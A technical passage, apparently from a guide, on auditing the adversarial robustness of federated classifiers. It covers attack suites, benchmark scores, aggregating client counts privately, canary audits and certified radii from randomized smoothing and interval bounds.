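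In Croce and Hein's comparison, the four attacks individually left one CIFAR-10 model with accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Combined, they left it with 29.35%, lower than any single attack did.

A model with random components can classify the same input correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the auditor has to define a successful attack in advance. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

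### Current practice and the best scores

Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a typical example, reports clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an older optimisation attack, and AutoAttack.

Some researchers shorten the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB and uses only a quarter of the test images (2,500 for CIFAR-10), which gives scores about half a point higher than on RobustBench. At a robust accuracy near 75%, the random choice of 2,500 images can move the score by about 1.7 points either way, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust.

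In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, which uses a perturbation budget of 8/255. The top model, MeanSparse, had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The average robust accuracy across the list was 53.44%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different model first, possibly because it used an older version of the list.

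Auditors can check their results against these figures. A federated CIFAR-10 model that appears to keep 80% accuracy at 8/255 would beat every model on the list, so the test is probably faulty. The fully trained federated model of Li and colleagues kept less than half that accuracy. Medical scans and speech need their own baseline, which auditors can get by running the same attacks on an undefended model.

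### Accuracy curves and smallest changes

A single score describes a single budget, and two models can look equal at one budget and different at another. El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025), in *RobQFL*, compared central and federated training for a small simulated quantum neural network that recognises three handwritten digits:

| $\varepsilon$ | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 79.5% |
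| 0.01 | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 32.9% | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two models look the same at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ or $0.2$, but the central model is 8 points more accurate at $0.1$. A curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ would show this and also reveal some faulty attacks, since accuracy should never rise as $\varepsilon$ grows and should reach zero when $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

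An auditor can get the same curve by finding the smallest change that breaks each input. FAB does this, and so does the older C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which maximises

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\|\delta\| .$$

A large $\lambda$ penalizes big changes heavily, so the attack searches for the value of $\lambda$ that gives the smallest successful change. We write $r_i$ for the size of that change on input $i$, with $r_i=0$ if the model was wrong before the attack. The accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with $r_i>\varepsilon$.

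Suppose the smallest changes that make a model misclassify five images are 0, 2, 3, 9 and 12 brightness steps, where 0 means the model already gets the image wrong. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 2 and 40% at 8. The list also identifies the image that breaks after 2 steps, which can't be identified from the accuracy at 8. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, likewise consider the usual averages too coarse to reveal the most vulnerable inputs.

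Each $r_i$ is only the smallest change the attacks found, and a better attack might find a smaller one. If several attacks ran, the auditor should keep the lowest value for each input. If none succeeded, the auditor should record "none found up to 16/255", or whatever the largest budget was.

### Summary scores for federated models

Pejo proposes two scores for a global model, both running from 0 to 1. Resilience is the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under PGD, which is simply one minus the attack success rate. Reliability is the share of all inputs whose predicted label stays the same after the addition of random noise:

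$$\text{resilience}=1-\Pr[M(x)\ne M(x+a)\mid M(x)=y],\qquad \text{reliability}=1-\Pr[M(x)\ne M(x+n)],$$

where $a$ is the attack's change and $n$ is the noise. Pejo wanted scores that don't reward a model just for being accurate, in order to measure what each client contributes to robustness separately from accuracy. For that purpose, the design makes sense.

Resilience can be badly misleading for a release decision because, like attack success rate, it excludes inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. A model that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect score on both measures.

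This may explain one of Pejo's results. On CIFAR-10, both scores were around 0.9 after the first training round, then fell to between 0.05 and 0.3 as the model became more accurate. A barely trained model that gives most images the same label would produce that pattern, so the fall doesn't prove that training made the model more vulnerable. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.3 is also very large, about 76 of 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

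El Maouaki and colleagues propose two scores that average over many tests. In their experiments, a share $\gamma$ of 15 clients used adversarial training. The accuracy–robustness area is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.5 for one value of $\gamma$. The robustness volume also averages over $\gamma$:

$$\text{RV}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}\gamma_{\max}}\int_0^{\gamma_{\max}}\!\!\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}A(\gamma,\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\,d\gamma,$$

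where $A$ is accuracy as a fraction. The table compares two ways of assigning attack budgets to the clients during training.

| Score | Moderate budgets (0.1 to 0.2) | Strong budgets (0.3 to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness volume | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Area, no clients trained adversarially | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Area, 75% of clients | 0.161 | 0.126 |
| Area, all clients | 0.166 | 0.179 |

The strong budgets were the best of those tested when every client took part, but with 75% of clients they were the worst, and worse than no adversarial training. The robustness volume reduces this reversal to a small difference, between 0.153 and 0.145. A released model has one value of $\gamma$, so the volume describes a training method rather than the model the auditor has to judge.

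The area describes a single model, but it depends heavily on the largest budget in the test, $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Dividing by $\varepsilon_{\max}$ doesn't remove this dependence, although El Maouaki and colleagues say it does. If a model has 80% accuracy up to a budget of 0.1 and 0% beyond it, its normalized area is 0.16 when the test runs to 0.5 and 0.40 when it runs to 0.2. Anyone who reports an area should also publish the curve and mark the budgets that the audit plan allows.

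## Auditing without collecting the clients' data

An attack needs labelled inputs to start from, and in a federation most of the relevant ones are on machines the auditor can't access. A company that trained its model centrally can set aside part of its data and attack the model on that. A federation's server has the model but usually none of the data it will be used on. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, call evaluating models under these conditions federated evaluation. Most systems built for it measure ordinary performance, so an auditor has to adapt them to attacks.

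### Where the test inputs can come from

A public dataset is the easiest source of test data to use. Anyone can repeat the test, and the auditor can inspect every altered input. But public data may not resemble the clients' data, and Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATR-Bench* that federated models often do worse on data from outside the federation. A low score may therefore be due to unfamiliar images, and even a high score doesn't show that the model is robust at a hospital with an unusual scanner. The paper on *OpenFL*, an open-source library for federated learning, raises the same problem with medical imaging competitions. Their data come from controlled settings at a few institutions, so it is often unclear how well even the winning models would do on real clinical data.

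Some servers hold a reserve set of inputs that clients agreed to hand over. This set is closer to the real data than a public set, but Xiong and colleagues say that real applications can hardly meet the assumption of a clean dataset on the server. They were criticising defences against dishonest clients, but an auditor has the same difficulty. Only clients whose rules allow it can contribute, so the hospital with the strictest privacy rules will be missing. And if the server trained on the reserve set, as in REVERB-FL, the auditor can't also use it as a test.

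Synthetic data can fill known gaps in audit data, such as missing examples of road signs in snow. A generator trained on public data tends to repeat the gaps in that data, while one trained on clients' data may reproduce private records. Ashraf and colleagues warn of both lost diversity and leaks. Generated inputs can also have wrong labels, in which case auditors can't tell whether a changed prediction is an error.

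The remaining option is for clients to run the attacks on their own data and return only counts. This is the only option that tests the model on the inputs it will receive in use. However, the auditor can't see those inputs and has to trust the clients' staff to notice wrong labels and altered inputs that should be relabeled. Local tests also don't cover future clients, such as a hospital that joins next year. A release decision should normally give the most weight to the local results, with a public dataset used to check the attack code.

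### Running the attacks at the clients

Hospitals have already run ordinary performance tests this way on a large scale. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that sends models to hospitals and brings back only scores. In a brain-tumour challenge, it tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The sites don't need a network connection while the test runs, which makes it easier to check exactly what information leaves them. Early users complained that the error logs lacked detail, which an auditor who can't see the data will need.

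For a robustness audit, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The auditor sends every client the same model file, attack code, perturbation budget and random seeds.
2. Each client runs the code on a few public inputs and checks that it gets the auditor's results, which should expose any difference in how it scales its inputs.
3. Each client attacks its own held-out inputs, which must not have been in the training data, and combines the attacks input by input.
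4. The client's staff look at a sample of the altered inputs and discard invalid ones.
5. The client returns three counts: its inputs ($n_k$), those the model classifies correctly before any attack ($a_k$), and those it still classifies correctly under every attack ($r_k$).
6. The server adds up the counts.

An input should count towards $r_k$ only if the model also classifies the unaltered version correctly, because a real attacker can leave the input unchanged. Some published scores don't follow this rule. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested several forms of federated adversarial training with 15 clients. One of them averaged 12.45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images and 25.27% under PGD, but under this rule its robust accuracy can't be higher than 12.45%.

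For personalised models, the auditor also needs to find out whether client A can fool client B. Ideally, A would make adversarial examples and send them to B, but those examples contain A's private data. B could instead use A's model to make the examples from its own inputs, though the model may also reveal something about A's data. If A refuses, the auditor can make the examples from public inputs or train a stand-in for A's model.

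Sending the tests to clients also carries a risk. Karargyris and colleagues note that giving a model to test sites exposes it in a new way. Clients of a shared model usually have it already, but a dishonest client who receives an attack written specifically for the model's defence could use it against the model. The auditor may prefer to run such an attack on public data.

### Why clients should send counts

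Robust accuracy is easy to combine, because weighting each client's score by its number of inputs gives exactly the pooled score:

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{r_k}{n_k}=\frac{\sum_k r_k}{n},\qquad n=\sum_k n_k .$$

For many other scores, averaging the participants' results doesn't give the score on the combined data. In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) split several datasets among four participants and compared the weighted average of their scores with the score on all the data together. Accuracy always matched. Weighted precision, which measures how often the model is right when it predicts a class, was off by as much as 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, on a split of CIFAR-10 where certain classes were each held by only one participant. They propose that participants send quantities that can be added up, such as counts of correct and incorrect predictions, and that the score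 be calculated only at the end.

Attack success rate has the same problem as precision, because its denominator is the number of initially correct inputs. Suppose two clients have 1,000 inputs each. At the first, the model gets 900 right and the attack breaks 450 of them, a rate of 50%. At the second, the model gets 100 right and the attack breaks 90, a rate of 90%. Averaging the two rates by number of inputs gives 70%, but the attack breaks 540 of the 1,000 initially correct inputs across both clients, or 54%. The auditor can calculate this rate from the three counts as $(\sum_k a_k-\sum_k r_k)/\sum_k a_k$.

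### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' counts without learning any single count. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 600, 600 and 10 inputs that survive the attacks. A and B share the secret number 250, A and C share 700, and B and C share 90.

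- A sends 600 + 250 + 700 = 1,550.
- B sends 600 − 250 + 90 = 440.
- C sends 10 − 700 − 90 = −780.

The three messages add up to 1,210, the correct total, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols draw the secret numbers from a huge range and let sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a single message looks random. They also need a way to recover when a client drops out halfway.

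Cormode and Markov (2022) point out in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* that this protection has a limit, because anyone who knows the total and every count but one can find the last by subtraction. If A and B share their counts, they learn C's. The auditor can also reveal C's count by accident, by publishing one total that includes C and a later one that doesn't.

### Pooled, mean and worst-client figures

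Suppose nine clients each have 1,000 test inputs and a robust accuracy of 60%, and a tenth client has 100 inputs and a robust accuracy of 10%.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 5,410 / 9,100 | 59.5% | What share of the federation's test inputs does the model get right under attack? |
| Mean over clients | (9 × 60% + 10%) / 10 | 55% | How well does the model do, on average, for a client picked at random? |
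| Worst client | 10 / 100 | 10% | How badly does the model do for the client it protects least? |

The pooled figure suits a provider who cares about total errors, as long as clients' test sets are roughly proportional to their use of the model. It would have been 60% if the tenth client had done as well as the others, so that client's near-total failure lowers it by half a percentage point. The mean gives each client the same weight, which Stricker and colleagues consider informative about fairness. But the mean would be the same if all ten clients scored 55%, so only the worst-client figure shows the tenth client's failure.

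With 100 inputs, the 10% could partly be bad luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured robust accuracy, $n$ is now that client's number of inputs, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 10 correct out of 100, it runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. For 600 out of 1,000, it runs from 56.9% to 63.0%. The tenth client really is worse off. (The simpler textbook formula fails for small clients. If none of 20 inputs survives, it gives 0% plus or minus nothing, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%.)

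The lowest score among many clients needs more caution, because it can be low by chance even when all the clients are equally robust. If 100 clients had 100 inputs each and a true robust accuracy of 60%, the lowest measured score would typically be about 48%. One correction is to divide the permitted 5% error among the clients. With ten clients, each gets a 99.5% interval, which for the tenth client runs from 4.3% to 21.5%, still far below 60%. These intervals account only for chance variation in which inputs a client holds. They don't account for a stronger attack, and they are too narrow if the 100 images come from five patients.

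Few papers publish figures for individual clients. Qi and colleagues report robust accuracy only as an average over their 15 clients, which could hide a client left unprotected. Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, do report the worst client's result. They trained a language model to sort bank customers' questions into 20 categories, with data spread very unevenly across ten clients. In the adversarial versions, a small network generated the changes to the model's inputs.

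| Training | Worst client | Mean over clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.09% | 55.56% |
| Adversarial, one generator for all clients | 34.09% | 55.60% |
| Adversarial, a separate generator for each client | 38.18% | 54.50% |

Ranking the methods by mean accuracy alone would put the last one lowest, although it helped the worst client most. These accuracies were measured on unaltered questions, so they show how unevenly ordinary accuracy can be spread across clients but don't measure robustness. The worst client's gain may also amount to only about two more correct answers, if it had just 44 test questions, since 15 correct answers out of 44 would give the reported 34.09%. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 44 runs from 22% to 49%.

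In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a study at three real hospitals, further training rounds improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others. These results were also on clean inputs, but they suggest that the choice of which round to release can favour one client over another.

### Small clients and revealing counts

A count can give away private information if it covers very few people. Cormode and Markov observe that knowing whether a model's prediction matches a label can effectively reveal the label. If a clinic reports one patient and one correct prediction, anyone who can run the model on that patient's scan can work out the diagnosis. Breaking counts down by class makes this worse, because even a large hospital may have only two cases of a rare disease.

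Secure aggregation hides such counts, but it also hides how badly the worst client does. An audit can avoid this by borrowing the histograms that Cormode and Markov use for classifier scores. Each client works out its own robust accuracy and sends ten numbers, one per accuracy band, with a 1 for the band it falls into and 0 for the rest. In the example, the sums would show nine clients in the band from 60% to 70% and one in the band from 10% to 20%. The auditor learns that one client has low robust accuracy but not which one, while that client knows its own result. Ten hospitals might find it simpler to show their counts to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but not to each other.

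Another protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the result would look almost the same if any one record were missing. A parameter sets the strength, with smaller values meaning more noise. Papers call it $\varepsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget, so here it is $\epsilon_{\text{priv}}$. For $M$ clients with one input each, Cormode and Markov give these approximate errors in accuracy, leaving out constant factors:

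- Secure aggregation without noise: 0.
- Noise shared out among the clients, with secure aggregation: $1/(\epsilon_{\text{priv}}M)$.
- Enough noise at each client to protect it alone: $1/(\epsilon_{\text{priv}}\sqrt M)$.

With $\epsilon_{\text{priv}}=1$ and 10,000 phones, the errors with noise are about 0.01 and 1 percentage points. With 100 phones, they are about 1 and 10 points, and a 10-point error would spoil most audits. A hospital with 100 inputs has less of a problem because it can add noise once to its total. An error of one or two in a count of 10 changes its score by one or two points, much less than the width of the Wilson interval. The noise hides any one patient but doesn't hide a bad score for the hospital.

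### Clients who report falsely

Clients can have reasons to report scores that are falsely high or falsely low. A company that wants the product released may report high scores, as may someone who plans to attack the model and wants it to pass the audit. A competitor may report low scores. Other clients may make up a number to save computing time.

The damage from a false report depends on which figure the auditor uses. If the tenth client in the example claims 10,000 inputs, all of them correct under attack, the pooled figure rises from 59.5% to 81%. Clients should therefore declare their number of inputs before they see the model's results, and the auditor should cap how much any one of them can count. Inflated sizes don't affect the mean over clients, but a company that registers as five clients is counted five times. Pejo cites work showing that payment by contribution can encourage participants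 to split up their data. If the worst client sends a false report, the auditor loses the warning that its true result would have given.

Discarding reports that look odd would remove the tenth client's 10%, which was reported honestly and is the result the auditor needs. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that systems for spotting attackers often misjudge legitimate clients with unusual data, who may then lose money, reputation or their place in the federation. An odd report is a reason to repeat the test at that client under supervision.

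Zero-knowledge proofs can help with part of this. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) uses them to let a client prove that its result meets a threshold without revealing the result. But a correctly calculated result can still be misleading if the client picked its easiest inputs or invented some. A proof that covers only the final score also wouldn't show that the client ran the attack properly.

Random rechecks are less elegant but probably more useful, at least for institutions. The client first sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of inputs and results, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 50 inputs at random, and an inspector visits to rerun them. If 10% of the results are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.5%. The inspector should also compare the list with the client's records, in case the client left out difficult cases.

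### Devices too weak for the work

An ordinary accuracy test on 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 forward passes, each of which calculates one prediction. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) presents needing only forward passes as an advantage of federated evaluation over training, which also needs the more compute-intensive backward pass to get gradients. White-box attacks lose this advantage because they need backward passes too. A 20-step attack on 1,000 inputs needs 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes, and using five random starts raises that to 100,000 of each. Square Attack, at its limit of 5,000 queries per input, could take five million forward passes on the same inputs.

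Qi and colleagues timed adversarial training, which includes this kind of attack. For ViT-B, a mid-sized image model, one pass through a client's training data took 400 seconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, and 1,130 seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars. The training needed 4.86 GB of graphics memory. An audit would skip the weight updates, but most phones are far weaker than either machine.

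Large federations can spread the work out. The survey describes a system called Oort, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many clients it needs for an accurate result. To estimate a share to within $t$ with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

independent inputs. For 3 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 2,050, whether the federation has ten thousand phones or a billion. If 2,050 randomly chosen phones each attack one randomly chosen input, a phone has to do only 20 forward and backward passes, which it could manage while charging overnight.

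This estimates the mean over phones but can't identify the worst one, because a single input gives almost no information about its owner. The auditor can instead group phones by language, region or model and draw a separate sample of 2,050 from each group. The sample also has to include old phones. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021) assumes that only some users' devices have enough computing power for adversarial training, and the same will be true of attacks that need a lot of computation. If the weaker phones drop out, the audit covers only people with newer phones, whose data may differ from everyone else's. The auditor should therefore report how many phones in each group failed to finish, run a shorter attack on those phones, and keep its results separate.

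## Finding the weakest cases and proving limits

If 1% of a model's inputs fail after a change of a single brightness step, they lower its robust accuracy by at most one percentage point, but an attacker who can choose which photograph or message to alter will look for them. An auditor can look for these inputs by finding the smallest successful change for each test input, though this misses weak cases outside the test set and any changes the auditor's attacks didn't find. The auditor can also build difficult cases, or try to prove that no change below a certain size alters a prediction.

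### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller plant canaries, which are training examples with deliberately wrong labels, and then measure how small a change makes the trained model give the right answer again. They adapted the idea from audits of private training, where testers plant records to see whether a model reveals them. The audit has six steps:

1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data.
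2. For each training example that this model classifies correctly, find the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. The margin $m(x)$ is the correct class's logit minus the runner-up's.
3. Estimate how far an attacker could reduce that margin, and rank the examples by what would be left.
4. Take the lowest-ranked examples, 1% of the training set in the main experiment, and replace each label with the runner-up. The image stays the same, and no correctly labelled copy remains.
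5. Train a new model on this data with the defence under audit.
6. Keep the canaries for which the new model predicts the planted label. Run PGD on each of them towards its true label, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

The ranking in step 3 uses the score

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1 ,$$

where the last term adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries. It treats the model as linear around $x$. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the gradient's entries add up to 100. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, an attacker could cut the lead by about 3.1. The score is −1.1, so an attack would probably succeed.

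The recovery rate at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of learned canaries that return to their true label within that budget:

$$\text{recovery rate}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{learned canaries restored within }\varepsilon}{\text{learned canaries}} .$$

A canary's recovery radius is the smallest budget that restores it.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 500 canaries. After standard adversarial training, the model predicted the planted label for 337 of the canaries. PGD restored 61.13% of these at a budget of 4/255 and 91.10% at 8/255. The ordinary attack success rate at 8/255 was 36.82%.

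| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Canaries learned | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART (more weight on misclassified examples) | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that ordinary evaluation largely misses.

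### Whether easy recovery means weakness

The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% doesn't establish that conclusion, because an ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while recovery turns a wrong answer into the right one. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat, and the model has learned what cats look like from thousands of correctly labelled examples. A small perturbation could easily undo the planted error even if the model resists attacks on ordinary cat photographs.

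As a control, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score, and left that image's label unchanged. The trained model still gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 controls. PGD restored 118 of the 119 (99.16%), with an average change of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. High recovery therefore doesn't depend on planting false labels.

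They take this as evidence that the training data already contain naturally vulnerable examples, and that false labels only expose more of them. But the 119 controls were images the model already misclassified. The control attacks also aimed only at true labels, so they don't show how easily the correctly classified controls could be made to fail, which an auditor would want to know.

The researchers also chose images at random and gave them random wrong labels. The model learned only 15 of 500, but PGD restored 12 of those 15. Under standard adversarial training, every way of choosing canaries gave a recovery rate between 80% and 91%. If randomly chosen images are recovered almost as often as carefully chosen ones, the recovery rate is little evidence that the audit found the weakest inputs.

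Repetition made canaries harder to recover. In a separate experiment, the share of canaries learned rose from 25.0% with one copy of each in the training data to 60.2% with ten copies, while the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. So recovery seems to depend partly on how firmly a model has learned a false label. This could also explain the table, where TRADES learned almost all its canaries and had the lowest recovery rate. The difference between training methods may have little to do with their robustness. (The one-copy figures are also well below the 67.40% and 91.10% of the main experiment, although the method of choosing canaries was the same. Changing the random seed moved the main recovery rate by less than 3 points, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation.)

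The canary audit is best treated as a stress test of a training method, and its recovery rate shouldn't replace robust accuracy in a release decision. An auditor can use the ranking without the false labels by computing the same score for held-out inputs on the release candidate, then attacking the lowest-ranked 1% to push the model's predictions away from the true labels. This tests the release candidate on ordinary inputs and needs no extra training.

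### Canaries in a federation

Jung and Szyller assume an auditor who has the training data and can edit it. They tested only centralized training. Most of the extra computing time went to training the reference model, which took about 80 minutes on one high-end GPU with standard adversarial training. Choosing the canaries took 26 seconds, and attacking them took 36 seconds.

In a federation, each client would have to edit its own data. The server would send out a reference model, and clients would use it to score their examples, relabel the lowest-ranked ones and record the changes. After the federation trained again, each client would attack its own canaries and report how many it planted, how many the model learned and how many PGD restored at each budget. The server can add up these counts as it does for ordinary attacks.

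A client with 500 training images would plant only five canaries, and averaging its update with those of many other clients might erase the canaries' effect. The model also has little chance to learn canaries from a phone that takes part only once. If the model retains few canaries, the recovery rate depends on a handful of images, possibly all from clients that train often.

The server may also mistake canaries for an attack, because flipping labels is a common form of poisoning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, warns that outlier removal can flag honest clients when data are highly non-IID. Switching off the server's filters for the audit would change the training method under test and give a dishonest client an excuse for real poisoning.

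The model with canaries shouldn't be deployed, because relabelling lowered clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16% in the central experiment. A federation would therefore need a second full training run, which a few hospitals might agree to but a phone company probably wouldn't. For most federations, attacking the lowest-ranked held-out inputs is more practical.

### The randomized smoothing radius

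An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that alters a prediction, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If the best attack on an image needs a change of 0.9 and the certified radius is 0.3, the smallest change that alters the prediction is between 0.3 and 0.9.

Randomized smoothing produces such certificates for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that most later work uses. Their method starts with an ordinary classifier $f$, adds random noise to many copies of an input, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

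$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\eta)=c],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each input value. Suppose $f$ gives the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The certified radius in the $\ell_2$ norm is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

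The formula comes from asking which classifier would be easiest to fool, given only $p$:

1. An attacker who changes $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. The worst classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with every wrong answer on the side towards which the attacker moves.
3. A share $p$ of the cloud lies on the correct side, so the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
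4. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share on the correct side is now $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
5. That share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by up to 82 brightness steps without changing the prediction. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value could change by only about 1.5 steps.

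The usual test budget of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74 on these images. A guarantee within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.32 therefore doesn't cover that budget, and an auditor shouldn't put the two kinds of score in the same column.

### The cost of many predictions

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a value that $p$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value is one half or less, the method abstains. These are the radii for $\sigma=0.25$ with different numbers of copies:

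| Noisy copies per input | Radius if 90% get the top label | Radius if all get the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Testing 100 times as many noisy copies of an input increases its certified radius only slightly when 90% of the copies receive the same label. The increase is larger when nearly all the copies agree, because the number of copies limits how large a radius can be certified. The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately, so about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

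Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the certified radii instead. In the phone audit, a full certificate for one image would take 100,100 forward passes, while the 20-step attack takes 40 passes.

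The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so it doesn't apply if the released app runs $f$ just once per input. The app has to run $f$ on many noisy copies of each input. It can use fewer copies than the audit did, but then it abstains more often. On ImageNet, predictions with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds each, and the model abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius, so a product needs a plan for inputs that get no answer.

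Smoothing doesn't usually rescue a model after training. The theorem holds for any classifier, but a network that never saw noisy images will often mislabel the noisy copies and get tiny radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii and costs accuracy: on ImageNet, a model with $\sigma=0.25$ had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while one with $\sigma=1$ had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3. (Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.)

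### Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits

Other certificates use no random noise and apply to the unmodified network. Interval methods replace each input value with a range and calculate a range for every later value. Suppose one input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. Its output lies between $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and $1.2-0.1=1.1$. If the final range for the correct class's score lies entirely above the range for every other score, no change within the input ranges can alter the prediction.

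Simple interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide. If a network subtracts a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. Zonotopes, a more precise kind of range, represent which values depend on each other, but they require more computation.

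Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, used zonotopes to certify federated models. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 40.24% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was 60% at 1/255 and 0% at 4/255 and 8/255. A certified accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that attacks succeed on every input. The model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore lies between 0% and about 40%, a range too wide to tell us much about its robustness.

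Training a network to have tight bounds narrows the gap but usually lowers accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model that Jung and Szyller trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with more precise linear ones, reached only 35.94% clean accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues called certified training in federated learning an open challenge.

Another method limits how strongly the network can amplify a change. If the vector of class scores can never move by more than $L$ times the $\ell_2$ size of the input change, $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting radius for the $\ell_2$ norm:

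$$R=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is about 0.99. Computing it takes a single forward pass, which a phone can handle. But ordinary training produces networks whose known upper limit on $L$ is so large that the radii are too small to be useful, so the clients have to train a network with a built-in limit on $L$.

A limit on how much each linear layer amplifies its input can still hold after federated averaging. If every client keeps each layer's amplification at or below 1, the averaged layer's amplification is also at or below 1, because the norm of an average can't exceed the average of the norms. The server can check this from the averaged weights without any client data. The certified radii still depend on the gap between the model's top two scores, so clients have to measure that gap on their own inputs.

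### Certificates for federated models

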